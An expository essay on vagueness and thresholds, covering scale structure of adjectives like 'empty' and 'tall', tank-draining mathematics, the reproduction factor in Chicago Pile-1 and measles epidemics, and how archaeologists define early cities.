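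Disputes about gradual change often go wrong when people use evidence of one kind to support a claim of another. The pension doesn't show that a man's life is ruined at setting 400, and the French figures don't show that a firm changes its nature when it hires its fiftieth employee. Pointing out that nothing happens to the man's body at exactly 400 isn't a good objection to the pension either, because the insurer needs a number that is easy to check and reasonably close to the settings at which people stop being able to work. If most people can't work beyond 250, the insurer should lower the number, even though no one can say exactly where their disability begins.

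## Endpoints set by the scale

The lowest setting on the self-torturer's dial is 0, where the device is off, so nobody has to find this endpoint by experiment or fix it by policy. Some ordinary words, such as "empty", also describe endpoints. One theatre can be emptier than another, but none can be emptier than a theatre with nobody in it.

Words like "empty" seem to escape the sorites argument. For "tall", the argument moves in 400 steps of one millimetre from a tall man of 190 centimetres to the conclusion that a man of 150 centimetres is tall too. For "empty", the corresponding premise is that if a theatre with n people in it is empty, so is one with n+1. This premise fails at n = 0, because a theatre with one person in it isn't empty. Tolerance therefore doesn't even seem to hold for "empty", at least when people use the word strictly.

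### Open and closed scales

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), the linguists Kennedy and McNally attribute this difference to the scales associated with the words. A scale is an ordered set of degrees, such as heights or prices. A closed scale has a lowest or a highest value, and an open scale has neither. Some scales are closed at only one end. A chemical, for example, can be completely pure but not completely impure. The scale of fullness is closed at both ends, since a glass can be completely full or completely empty.

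Calling something tall requires a standard, a minimum height that it has to reach. Kennedy and McNally call "tall" and "expensive" relative adjectives because their standards depend on what speakers are comparing. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but very expensive compared with a mountain bike called Pathfinder.

"Straight" and "bent" are absolute adjectives, which have standards at an end of the scale. "Straight" has a maximum standard, so a rod must be as straight as possible for the word to apply. "Bent" has a minimum standard, so any bend is enough. Both words still allow for degrees, since one bent rod can be straighter than another. Words like "extinct" don't, so it would be odd to say that dinosaurs are more extinct than another vanished animal.

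Modifiers help show what kind of scale a word uses. "Completely" and "perfectly" normally pick out the highest degree, so they need a scale that has one. "Slightly" goes with words that apply to any amount above the lowest.

| Word | With "slightly" | With "completely" or "perfectly" | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall | odd | odd | relative |
| bent | natural | odd | minimum |
| open | natural | natural | minimum |
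| straight | odd | natural | maximum |
| empty | odd | natural | maximum |

The test has exceptions. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, points out that "slightly long" is acceptable if it means "slightly too long", because the greatest acceptable length then provides a minimum. "Completely" and "totally" can also just mean "very". Someone can be totally intrigued by bowling even if a friend is more intrigued, but a line isn't totally straight if it could be straighter.

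The scale of "tall" counts as open even though nothing has a height below zero. Kennedy and McNally defend this kind of classification by looking at the opposite word. "Short" uses the same scale in reverse, so if the scale included a lowest height, we could call something of that height "completely short", but nobody says this. Similarly, something with a price of zero is "completely free" but not "completely cheap". Zero inhabitants is likewise the standard for "uninhabited" but not for "small", although both words can describe a town's population.

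Absolute adjectives also permit inferences that relative ones don't. If a door isn't open, it is closed, but a door that isn't large may be middling in size rather than small. A door is closed at the lowest degree of openness and open at every degree above it, with nothing in between, so a half-open door is open. But a half-dead plant isn't dead, because "dead" has a maximum standard.

Kennedy gives a further example with two lines that differ very slightly in length and in how bent they are. It would be odd to call one of them "the long line", although "the longer line" would be fine. But people can call one "the straight line" and the other "the bent line". This is good evidence that speakers can draw sharp distinctions with absolute words but not with "long".

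### Why speakers use the ends

People put the standard for "straight" at the end of the scale, though they could have used the word for anything straighter than average. Kennedy and McNally suggest that we generally prefer interpretations that depend less on context. Two people who have never discussed rods can both take "straight" to mean "as straight as possible" and understand each other. They can't do this with "long", because there is no greatest length, so they have to consider how long other rods are or what the rod is for.

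Kennedy describes choosing a standard as a coordination problem. The speaker and listener need to settle on the same one, and the ends of a scale are obvious choices. Similarly, two people who had to meet on a long pier but hadn't agreed where might both walk to the end.

Kennedy also describes a rival explanation by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, in which listeners work out the standard from what they know about the things in question. Most nails are of medium length, so listeners remain unsure where "long" begins. But many nails are straight or almost straight, so listeners can infer that the standard for "straight" is at or near that end of the scale. The two explanations may differ on a nail with a barely measurable bend. If the standard is exactly at the end, the nail isn't straight, but on Lassiter and Goodman's account it might be.

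Kennedy and McNally treat an endpoint standard as the default for words with closed scales, but they allow exceptions. A word whose scale has no end can't have an endpoint standard.

### Changes that can be completed

The same distinction applies to verbs for gradual change, many of which come from adjectives. "Lengthen" comes from "long", and the verb "empty" comes from the adjective. Jennifer Hay, Christopher Kennedy and Beth Levin proposed in 1999 that the adjective's scale helps determine whether such a change has an end. Kennedy and Levin developed the idea in *Measure of Change* (2008), where the verb's meaning includes a function that measures how far something moves along a scale during an event. If a tank's contents fall from 1,000 litres to 400, for example, the change is 600 litres.

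Linguists call an event telic if its description includes a point at which it is complete, and atelic if it doesn't. The usual test is whether the description goes with "in an hour" or "for an hour". "They emptied the tank in an hour" is telic, because the emptying was complete when nothing was left. "The icicle lengthened for an hour" is atelic. If someone said it had lengthened *in* an hour, a listener would want to know what length it was supposed to reach.

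McNally's *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements* summarises Kennedy and Levin's view that a verb can be telic or atelic if its adjective has a maximum standard, but must be atelic if its adjective is relative. "Empty" can therefore be atelic, as in "The tank emptied for an hour before somebody closed the valve."

Apparent exceptions include "The soup cooled in ten minutes", an example from Kennedy and Levin's chapter that Leal (2010) quotes in a review. The sentence is telic although "cool" is a relative adjective. Presumably the speaker has a particular temperature in mind, perhaps the one at which he can eat the soup. Likewise, a tailor can lengthen a pair of trousers in an hour because her customer has told her how long they should be. These targets are thresholds, not endpoints, since the soup could get cooler and the trousers longer. Another diner or customer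 might have chosen a different target.

A limited quantity can also give a change an end. Someone can eat rice for an hour, but if he eats a bowl of rice, he has finished when the bowl is empty. Kennedy and McNally think such events explain why many adjectives have closed scales. Each stage of eating an orange uses up part of it, so the orange can be half eaten or completely eaten. Needing something has no such stages. During a drought, a coast may need rain more and more, but the rain never becomes "completely needed". The need can end when it rains, but it hasn't been completed.

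The growth of a settlement is more like the need for rain. A town can stop growing at 80,000 people, but that doesn't complete its growth, and "the town grew in ten years" sounds unfinished unless the town had a target. "The town emptied in ten years" sounds fine. So does "fully automated", which suggests that automation could also be completed. But the test only shows how people describe these changes, not whether any particular town will empty.

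Linguists also disagree about where a telic change ends. Kate Kearns contrasts the traditional view, on which "the sky cleared" means that the sky became clear, with the view of Hay, Kennedy and Levin, who place the end at the highest degree on the scale. The end is the same on both views if "clear" means "completely clear", but if a sky with one wisp of cloud is already clear, the change ends earlier on the traditional view.

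### Whether anything is really flat

Peter Unger, from whom Kennedy and McNally take the term "absolute", argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that almost nothing is truly flat. A surface is flat only if no surface could be flatter, and any real table has bumps that show up under a microscope. He treated "certain" the same way. Since he also thought that knowledge requires certainty, he concluded that people know almost nothing. The meaning of "flat" is clear enough, unlike that of "heap", which he later claimed applies to nothing because the word is incoherent.

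One can accept this claim about "flat" and add that people speak loosely. If a dozen people are sitting in a large theatre, "the theatre is empty tonight" is strictly false, but a listener still learns what he wants to know. Peter Lasersohn calls the range of harmless departures from an expression's strict meaning its "pragmatic halo". The size of the halo depends on context, so a dozen people would be too many for a twenty-seat theatre to be called empty.

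Kennedy and McNally support this with a joke in which someone offers a friend another beer because his glass is empty, and the friend replies that it isn't, because it still has a few drops in it. The joke works because the friend is strictly right. It wouldn't work if he denied that a tall glass was tall because taller ones exist.

Unger could accept all of this, because he also explained ordinary talk of flat things as loose use. The reply only removes the impression that we ought to stop talking this way. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis went further, arguing that "the table is flat" can be true by the standards of an ordinary conversation. Someone who mentions microscopes raises the standards, and the table is not flat by the new ones, but this doesn't make the earlier statement false.

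On either account, the sorites returns once people use "empty" loosely. If a theatre with a dozen people is empty enough for the manager's purposes, a theatre with thirteen presumably is too. The manager can escape the argument by using "empty" strictly, an option that Kennedy, following Manfred Pinkal, describes as a natural precisification. Someone who has called a man tall lacks this option and can make the word precise only by choosing a number.

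Another objection is that some of these words don't have a strict maximum standard. In *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, Siu discusses a speaker who calls two towels clean but adds that the red one is cleaner than the blue one. If "clean" meant "as clean as possible", this would be a contradiction, because the blue towel couldn't be both perfectly clean and less clean than the red one. A defender of the maximum standard can reply that the speaker uses "clean" loosely the first time, but Siu challenges this reply. The reply also seems less natural for beliefs than for speech. A hotel guest who thinks her towels are clean doesn't seem mistaken, even if she knows that no towel is free of every speck.

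Kennedy and McNally mention that the maximum can also be defended by measuring in coarser units. A line of 11¾ inches may count as reaching the end of a foot-long ruler marked only in half inches. In the same way, both towels could reach the top of a coarse scale of cleanness, and the speaker would then switch to a finer scale to compare them. This is possible, but if it were the whole explanation, "both glasses are empty, but this one is emptier" should sound just as good, and it sounds worse. It is probably best to decide word by word, since the case for a strict maximum is stronger for "empty" than for "clean".

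Even with a strict standard, one has to know what counts. An empty fuel tank still contains air, and a manager who calls his theatre empty doesn't count the ushers. If the last resident of a town moves away but returns every summer, it may be unclear whether the town is uninhabited, because the word "resident" is vague. Once people agree on who is a resident, they can tell whether the number is zero.

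### Endpoints that a process never reaches

A scale can have an end that a particular process never reaches. Suppose that a tank contains 1,000 litres of water and loses half of its contents each hour. After t hours, the number of litres left is:

V(t) = 1,000 × (½)ᵗ

If a tank repeatedly loses half its contents, the amount left gets as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it, because half of a positive amount is still positive. A second tank of the same size loses a constant 500 litres an hour.

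| Hours | Litres left if half flows out each hour | Litres left if 500 flow out each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 | about 1 | 0 |
| 20 | about 0.001 | 0 |

Someone who measured the tanks only at the start and after one hour couldn't tell which would run dry. "Empty" means the same for both, and both keep getting emptier as long as they contain water. To know whether a tank will ever be empty, they would also need to know how the flow changes as the water runs low.

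It is tempting to say that the first tank never empties because it would have to go through infinitely many halvings. But the second tank goes through them too. Its contents fall to a half after one hour, to a quarter after another half-hour, to an eighth after another quarter of an hour, and so on. These times add up to two hours:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

In the first tank, every halving takes a full hour, so the total time has no limit.

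For many purposes, the first tank is soon empty enough. If its owner can tolerate a litre left in it, he has to wait about ten hours, and if he can tolerate only a millilitre, about twenty. Making the standard a thousand times stricter adds about ten hours. He chooses these thresholds and can calculate when the tank will reach each one, even though the formula gives no time for the endpoint.

The formula also treats water as infinitely divisible, but a thousand litres contain roughly 3.3 × 10²⁸ molecules, and after 95 hours the formula leaves less than one. A real tank that followed the rule until then would be dry after about four days. The first 999 litres would have gone in ten hours, and the last litre would have taken about 85 more. A forecaster who extended the early rate of loss to the end would therefore expect the tank to empty much sooner than it would.

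### The instant of change

If someone opens the valve at ten o'clock, the tank that loses 500 litres an hour becomes empty at noon. But noon itself presents a puzzle that would remain even if every word involved were exact.

Suppose there were a last instant at which the tank still held water and a first instant at which it was empty. If these were the same instant, the tank would be both empty and not empty at that instant. If they were different, there would be instants between them, because time is continuous, and at those instants the tank would be neither empty nor not empty. Each result seems impossible, so there can't be both a last instant of the old state and a first instant of the new one.

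Aristotle discusses this puzzle in Book VIII of the *Physics*, using the example of something that changes from white to not white. He assigns the dividing instant to the later state, so there is a first instant at which the thing is not white but no last instant at which it is white. This avoids the contradiction, but one can ask why the instant should belong to the later state rather than the earlier one.

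In a 1976 paper on Aristotle's treatment of the puzzle, Richard Sorabji argued that the choice isn't arbitrary when something moves continuously. A train that leaves a station has a last instant at its starting position but no first instant away from it, because however short a distance it has travelled, it was already away from that position earlier, when it had travelled half as far. For the same reason, it has a first instant at its destination but no last instant short of it.

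The same reasoning works for the tank if we treat water as continuous. At every instant before noon, some water is left, and some is still left halfway between that instant and noon. So there is no last instant at which the tank holds water. At noon the amount left is zero, so noon is the first instant at which the tank is empty.

This agrees with Aristotle's rule, but the start of the process doesn't. The tank is full until the valve opens at ten o'clock. At exactly ten, no water has flowed out yet, so this is the last instant at which the tank is full, and there is no first instant at which it is less than full. The dividing instant therefore belongs to the earlier state. At both the start and the finish of draining, the dividing instant belongs to the state at the end of the scale, full or empty.

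This argument depends on a quantity that passes through every value in between, but a count of people goes straight from one to zero. If a factory's last job ends at midnight, continuity doesn't determine whether the factory has one worker or none at exactly midnight. The employment contract could settle this, but the worker's pay would be the same either way because an instant has no duration.

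## Thresholds set by feedback

Some gradual changes have a definite threshold on a scale that continues on both sides of it. This can happen when the results of a process cause more of it, as when patients pass on an infection.

### The reproduction factor

The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of successors that each unit of a process produces. When a joke spreads by word of mouth, the units are the people who know it. If half of them tell it to one new person and the rest tell no one, k is 0.5. In nuclear physics, the units are neutrons, and the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before.

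If a chain starts with one unit, the next generation has k units on average, the one after that has k², and so on. The average total, T, is therefore:

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives:

kT = k + k² + k³ + …

The second series is the first without its opening 1, so T − kT = 1, and

T = 1/(1 − k)

This only works if the total is finite. After n generations, the total is (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k). If k is below one, kⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 1/(1 − k).

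| k | Distance below one | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 8 to the total, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900. When k is one, each generation is on average as large as the last, so the total has no limit. When k is above one, each generation is larger than the last, and growth continues until something runs out, such as people who haven't heard the joke. The formula no longer applies above one, where it would give, for example, a total of −2 for k = 1.5.

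Many processes with k below one keep going because they have an outside supply. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives the example of a reactor that receives 100 neutrons per generation from a separate source. If k is 0.6, the reactor settles at 250 neutrons per generation, which is 100/(1 − 0.6). The reaction is steady but not self-sustaining, because it would die out without the source. The same is true at k = 0.999, even though the output is then a thousand times the supply. Similarly, a group of factories that made almost all of its own spare parts but imported the rest would not be self-sustaining.

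### A heap of graphite and uranium

A famous case of a process crossing this threshold occurred in the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it in the autumn of 1942, in a racquets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. The reactor was literally a heap, and Fermi told a friend that he used "pile" as the ordinary English word for one.

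When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split a nucleus. But graphite, uranium and impurities also absorb some neutrons without any nucleus splitting, and other neutrons escape through the surface of the pile. In a larger pile a smaller share escapes, because the volume grows faster than the surface. Each new layer therefore raises k a little. Experiments with smaller structures had indicated that k would be between 1.03 and 1.07 in an infinitely large pile, depending on the materials. The builders needed to know how large a real pile had to be.

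*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the builders assembled and monitored a pile of graphite and uranium. They stacked about 385 tons of graphite bricks in layers roughly four inches thick and put lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in alternate layers, with the best materials near the centre. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the growing pile multiplied them. Every night, the builders left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity.

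This activity, A, would become infinite at the critical point, where k reaches 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* explains that it is hard to observe something approaching infinity, so Fermi looked for a quantity that would approach zero instead. He divided R², the square of the pile's effective radius, by A. If the materials had been just good enough for an infinitely large pile to reach k = 1, A would have grown in proportion to R², and the ratio would have stayed constant. With better materials, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical point.

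| Layers | Activity of the foil, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

A straight line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, about where Fermi located the critical point. A line through the values for layers 15 and 36 would have reached zero at about layer 49. The forecast was rough at first and became accurate as the pile neared the threshold. Reactor operators still use a similar method. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, they plot the inverse of the multiplication (1 − k) as they withdraw the control rods, and watch it approach zero.

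The builders had planned a sphere of about 75 layers but stopped at 57. Well before the critical layer, they had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they removed the strips once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to keep k below one.

### The last control rod

In *The First Pile*, Allardice and Trapnell (1946) reconstruct the events of 2 December 1942 from interviews with people who were there. By mid-morning, only one control rod was still holding the reaction back. At 10:37, Fermi told the physicist George Weil to pull it out until 13 feet remained inside. The neutron counters clicked faster, and the recorder's pen climbed to the level Fermi had predicted and stopped there. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six more inches, with the same result each time.

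At 11:35, a safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At about 3:25 that afternoon, Weil withdrew the control rod another foot, and this time the pen kept climbing. Fermi used his slide rule to check that the intensity was growing by the same factor every minute, then announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. Allardice and Trapnell write that he let it run for 28 minutes, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) gives less than five.

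Each time the pen levelled off, k was still below one, and the pile was multiplying its natural neutrons by a fixed factor. With the cadmium completely removed, k was about 1.0006, and Fermi reports that the intensity doubled roughly every minute. He stopped the first run at about half a watt. If nothing had interfered, another 21 minutes of doubling would have brought the power to a million watts.

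The pile looked no different when it crossed the threshold. Fermi recalled in a newspaper article, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), that "the event was not spectacular, no fuses burned, no lights flashed."

### Why "self-sustaining" has a threshold

The layers of Chicago Pile-1 formed a sorites series for "heap". One layer of bricks isn't a heap and 57 layers are, but nobody could say which layer made the difference. The same layers formed a series for "able to sustain a chain reaction", but here the tolerance premise, that one layer never makes the difference, was false. With the cadmium control rods removed, the pile couldn't sustain a reaction at 54 layers but could at 57.

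One is a special value of k because each generation multiplies the last by k. Over many generations, a process with k slightly below one dies out unless something outside restarts it, while a process with k slightly above one grows until something stops it. Passing a particular number isn't enough to make that number special, since the number of bricks also passed 10,000 at some point and the population of a growing settlement passes 50,000. The threshold at one doesn't depend on a ministry attaching a consequence to it or on how people use a word, and unlike an epistemicist's hidden boundary, it can be found by experiment.

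Nothing similar happens when someone adds a brick to a heap. The heap grows by one brick, and the next brick will have about the same effect, so there is no reason to set the threshold at one brick rather than another.

This threshold is a value of k, so the number of layers a pile needs to reach it depends on the circumstances. Purer graphite would have lowered the number. The weather also had an effect, because air absorbs neutrons. Fermi's team occasionally had to move the control rod a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Allardice and Trapnell claim that Fermi could predict the critical size "almost to the exact brick", but the brick that made the pile critical might have varied with the weather.

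The word "self-sustaining" is also somewhat vague. A pile slowly uses up its uranium, so it can't run forever, and people might disagree about how long a process has to last to count as self-sustaining. But this vagueness doesn't affect the distinction between a chain reaction that replaces its losses and one that doesn't.

### Epidemics

In an epidemic, k is the average number of people each patient infects. The Scottish researchers William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick showed in 1927 that epidemics have a threshold too. For measles, common estimates of k in a population without any immunity range from 12 to 18. Suppose it is 15, and that people mix evenly. If a share v of the population is immune, each patient infects only 15 × (1 − v) others. This is exactly one when

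v = 1 − 1/15 ≈ 93.3%

If 95% of people are immune, k is 0.75, and each infected traveller leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) = 4 cases, including the traveller's own. At 94%, k is 0.9 and the average is 10. At 93%, k is 1.05, and a single traveller can start an epidemic.

The epidemic eventually stops growing because patients who recover become immune and k falls again. The assumption of even mixing also matters. If 95% of a country is immune but only 80% of one town is, k in that town may be close to 3, and measles can spread there even though the national figure looks safe.

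### When the crossing blurs

Because k is an average, luck can hide the threshold in a small process. Suppose that each patient infects a random number of people (with what statisticians call a Poisson distribution) and that the population is too large to run out of people to infect. The chance that one infected traveller causes an outbreak of at least 100 cases is then:

| k | Chance of at least 100 cases |
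|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | about 2% |
| 1 | about 8% |
| 1.1 | about 19% |
| 2 | about 80% |

These chances rise smoothly as k passes one. At k = 1.1, more than four out of five outbreaks die out, so a health official who sees one outbreak end after three cases learns little about whether k is above or below one. In a village of 50 people, no outbreak can reach 100 cases. Outbreaks there get somewhat larger as k increases, but values above one don't produce the unlimited growth that would distinguish them from values below it.

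Random variation between individual chain reactions was not a problem for Chicago Pile-1. At half a watt, about 15 billion nuclei split every second, so the variation averaged out, and neutrons from spontaneous fission kept starting new chains.

The value of k may also be known only approximately. For measles, estimates of 12 and 18 put the required immunity at about 92% and 94%, so a country with 93% can't be sure that it is safe. Fermi's team faced the same problem. Once the pile was finished, they found that their earlier tests of its materials had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004, several times the 0.0006 by which the pile's k exceeded one. From those tests alone, they would have expected the pile to fall just short of the threshold. They got the critical layer right because they kept measuring the pile itself.

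Unlike vagueness, this is an uncertainty that better measurements can remove, for example by showing whether k is 0.997 or 1.0006.

### Thresholds and visible jumps

When k crosses one, the cause passes a threshold, but the effect may not change suddenly. The table below compares the total units produced so far in three chains that each start with one unit.

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1 | k = 1.001 |
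|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 22 million |

An observer would hardly notice a difference after 100 generations, but after 10,000 the lowest chain has practically ended and the highest is enormous. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation, which might be a fraction of a second for neutrons and two weeks for measles.

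The reaction in Fermi's pile changed slowly. Less than 1% of the neutrons from splitting uranium appear seconds or longer after the split rather than immediately. Because k exceeded one by less than this share, the reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, and their delay slowed its growth. When one of the control rods was a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time, a measure of how quickly the intensity changes, was about four hours. Someone who watched the instruments for a minute could easily have thought the reaction was steady. This slowness also made the pile easy to control by hand.

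Even the final size of an epidemic needn't jump. If k is the reproduction factor at the start, and people mix evenly, the share z of susceptible people who eventually catch the disease in a large epidemic satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−kz)

When k is below one, the only solution is zero. The solution is about 2% for k = 1.01, 18% for k = 1.1, and 80% for k = 2. Because the share infected starts rising from zero at k = 1, an epidemic just above the threshold can be small enough to overlook.

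A large change in a measurement may not mean that k has passed 1. The activity of the foil in Chicago Pile-1 rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still below the threshold. The chart of the first run also shows a sharp drop before the reaction became self-sustaining, but only because the scientists changed the scale of the recording instrument. Telling whether a process has crossed the threshold requires estimating k or finding out what happens when the outside supply stops.

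### Going back

Returning Chicago Pile-1 to safety was simple. Pushing the rod back to its critical position stopped the reaction from growing, and pushing it further in made the reaction die down. Other systems need a larger change to return across a threshold than they needed to cross it, because crossing changes the conditions that keep them on one side or the other.

In some shallow lakes, phosphorus from fertiliser feeds algae, which cloud the water and block light from the plants on the bottom. When the plants die, their roots no longer hold the mud in place, so waves stir it up and make the water even cloudier. Suppose the plants disappear when phosphorus reaches 150 micrograms per litre. Reducing it to 140 won't bring them back, because the loose mud still blocks the light. They may not return until phosphorus falls below 100. At 120, the lake can therefore be either clear or murky,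 depending on its history, so the phosphorus level alone isn't enough to tell which.

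## When a settlement becomes a city

Chicago Pile-1 could sustain a chain reaction at 57 layers but not at 54, regardless of what anyone called it. Settlements may have a similar threshold, a size at which a village has to become a different kind of place, which we could call a city. Archaeologists have looked for such a change in the earliest large settlements. Meanwhile, statisticians choose a size cutoff because they need figures.

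### Childe's ten criteria

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe made the best-known attempt to say what set the first cities apart. In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), he listed ten features, roughly as follows:

1. The settlement was larger and more densely populated than earlier ones.
2. Some residents worked full-time as craftsmen, merchants, officials or priests and didn't grow their own food.
3. Farmers handed over part of their harvest to a god or a king.
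4. The settlement had monumental public buildings.
5. A ruling class lived on the farmers' surplus.
6. People used writing.
7. They practised exact sciences, such as arithmetic and astronomy.
8. Specialist artists worked in sophisticated styles.
9. Merchants regularly imported raw materials over long distances.
10. People belonged to the community because they lived there, not because they were related.

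Archaeologists can approximately date some of the features used to distinguish cities from other settlements. At Uruk, in southern Iraq, the earliest clay tablets with writing are from the late 4th millennium BC. But most of these features come in degrees. A potter may farm for half the year, and a temple may be only slightly larger than the houses around it.

The list also has no rule for how many features a settlement needs to count as a city. Even if every settlement either had or lacked each feature, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and someone would have to decide which of them make a city.

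Gaydarska (2016), in *The City Is Dead! Long Live the City!*, objects that archaeologists apply such features inconsistently. If excavators find writing at only one of two neighbouring sites, they will call that one the city, because writing sets it apart locally. But when they compare different parts of the world, they accept cities that had no writing, such as the Inca capital, Cusco, and explain the lack of it as diversity. Gaydarska thinks the same problem affects monuments, fortifications and size.

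### One site and two definitions

Many archaeologists prefer a shorter definition. In 1938 the sociologist Louis Wirth defined a city as a relatively large, dense and permanent settlement of socially heterogeneous people. In *The difference within*, Raja and Sindbæk (2023) say this is arguably still the most widely cited definition. They point out that Wirth added heterogeneity because size alone doesn't make a city. Some farming settlements have been larger than some medieval cities without resembling them in other ways.

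The main alternative is the functional definition, under which a settlement is a city if its activities and institutions affect a wider hinterland. For example, it might have a king who rules the surrounding country or a market that draws buyers from other settlements.

Tikal, a Maya site in the forest of Guatemala, is a city under one of the two definitions but not the other. Early archaeologists thought it was a ceremonial centre where only a few priests lived. In the 1950s and 1960s, a team from the University of Pennsylvania mapped 16 square kilometres around the temples and found many low mounds. These turned out to be house platforms, which showed that far more people had lived at Tikal than archaeologists had supposed.

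Whether Tikal was a city depends on the definition used. In 1968 William Sanders and Barbara Price published plans of Tikal and Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, side by side at the same scale. Houses filled the centre of Teotihuacan, but there were few in the centre of Tikal. Using Wirth's definition, they concluded that only Teotihuacan was a city. On the functional definition, Tikal was one too, because it had large temples and a royal palace, and its kings had power far beyond the settlement.

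Both sides could accept every mound on the map. They disagreed about which features matter, as the two visitors did about whether a city needs a theatre. At other sites, the definitions conflict in the opposite way. Çatalhöyük, a Stone Age settlement in Turkey, had tightly packed houses, but excavators have found no palace, temple or other building that served a wider region. Raja and Sindbæk mention the reverse case in ancient Peru, where large ceremonial centres had few residents and most people lived in scattered villages.

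The functional definition is also vague. If any effect on outsiders were enough, a village would count as a city once its blacksmith served one customer from the next valley. Archaeologists therefore have to decide how much influence on outsiders a city needs.

### Scores in place of a definition

Michael E. Smith, an archaeologist who works on the Aztecs, defended Wirth's definition as a graduate student and later argued for the functional one. He now regards definitions as tools that researchers should choose to suit their questions. In his view, settlements are real things that archaeologists can dig up, while "city" is a category we apply to some of them.

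In *How Can Archaeologists Identify Early Cities?* (2016), Smith proposed recording a list of attributes for each settlement in a region. The list includes palaces, markets, planned public spaces and neighbourhoods. He later published these scores for four Aztec settlements:

| Settlement | Usual label | Population | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capilco | village | 100 | 4 |
| Cuexcomate | town | 800 | 17 |
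| Yautepec | capital of a city-state | 13,000 | 27 |
| Tenochtitlan | imperial capital | 210,000 | 35 |

The largest jump is between the village and the town, but Smith found that ordinary households lived in much the same way in the three smaller settlements, and that the main break in their wealth and way of life came between those three and Tenochtitlan. Where the break falls depends on what one measures and which settlements are in the table. For example, a settlement of 300 people might have filled the gap between Capilco and Cuexcomate.

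Gaydarska writes that the urban concept "has become unworkable". She concluded this after three seasons of work at Nebelivka, in Ukraine, where people of the Trypillia culture built some 1,500 structures on 236 hectares between about 3950 and 3800 BC. Most Trypillia settlements covered only two or three hectares. If people occupied all the structures at the same time, which is uncertain, Nebelivka had up to 10,000 inhabitants. It is a low-density urban centre by one set of current criteria and an overgrown village by another.

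Gaydarska proposes comparing each settlement with earlier and neighbouring ones on whatever variables suit the research question. Compared this way, Nebelivka stands out for its building projects and ideology but differs little from other sites in its economy and trade. We learn more from this than from calling it "urban" or "non-urban". However, it doesn't follow that the word "city" is useless. Her criticism is strongest against a single checklist for the whole world, and she admits that she still reluctantly uses "urban" and "non-urban".

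### Limits on living together

A more promising place to look for a real threshold is in the difficulty of living with many other people. In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982), the archaeologist Gregory Johnson gave the name "scalar stress" to the strain on a group's decision-making as the group grows. In a group of n members, the number of pairs who might have to come to an agreement is

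n(n − 1)/2

Six people form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. Johnson drew on studies of small groups to argue that decisions become difficult when more than about six parties have to agree without a leader. The group can then split, accept a leader, or combine its members into larger units, such as extended families, so that fewer parties have to negotiate.

There is good evidence that an increase in a group's size can force such changes. In *The Transition from Quantity to Quality* (2000), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro describes peoples of the North American Great Plains who spent most of the year in separate bands. In summer the bands gathered for a communal buffalo hunt, and the large camp had a chief, a council and a police force until the bands separated again.

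But a growing settlement would pass many such thresholds. Suppose that every leader can coordinate exactly six households or six lower-ranking leaders, and that a household has five people. One level of leaders is then enough for 6 households, two levels for 36, and five levels for 6⁵ = 7,776, or 38,880 people. The next household would require a sixth level, but it would be odd to say that the sixth level made the settlement a city when the first five hadn't. In practice, the leaders would probably accept a seventh subordinate for a while before adding a level.

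Nebelivka suggests that people can also manage large numbers without obvious rulers. Its houses formed more than 140 neighbourhoods of 3 to 25 households, and the neighbourhoods formed 14 quarters. The site also had 24 unusually large buildings that its excavators call Assembly Houses. Gaydarska reports no material signs of differences in social rank. The residents may have limited scalar stress by dealing with one another as neighbourhoods and quarters, although we can't tell from a ground plan how they made decisions.

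In *The Limits of Settlement Growth* (1995), Roland Fletcher argued that a settlement's area is limited by how much contact people can tolerate and how far they can communicate effectively. To grow past these limits, settlements need new means of managing contact and communication, such as walls, writing or mechanised transport. In Gaydarska's summary of his three limits, societies changed from mobile bands to settled villages at 1–2 hectares, from villages to agrarian states at 100 hectares, and to industrial cities at 100 square kilometres.

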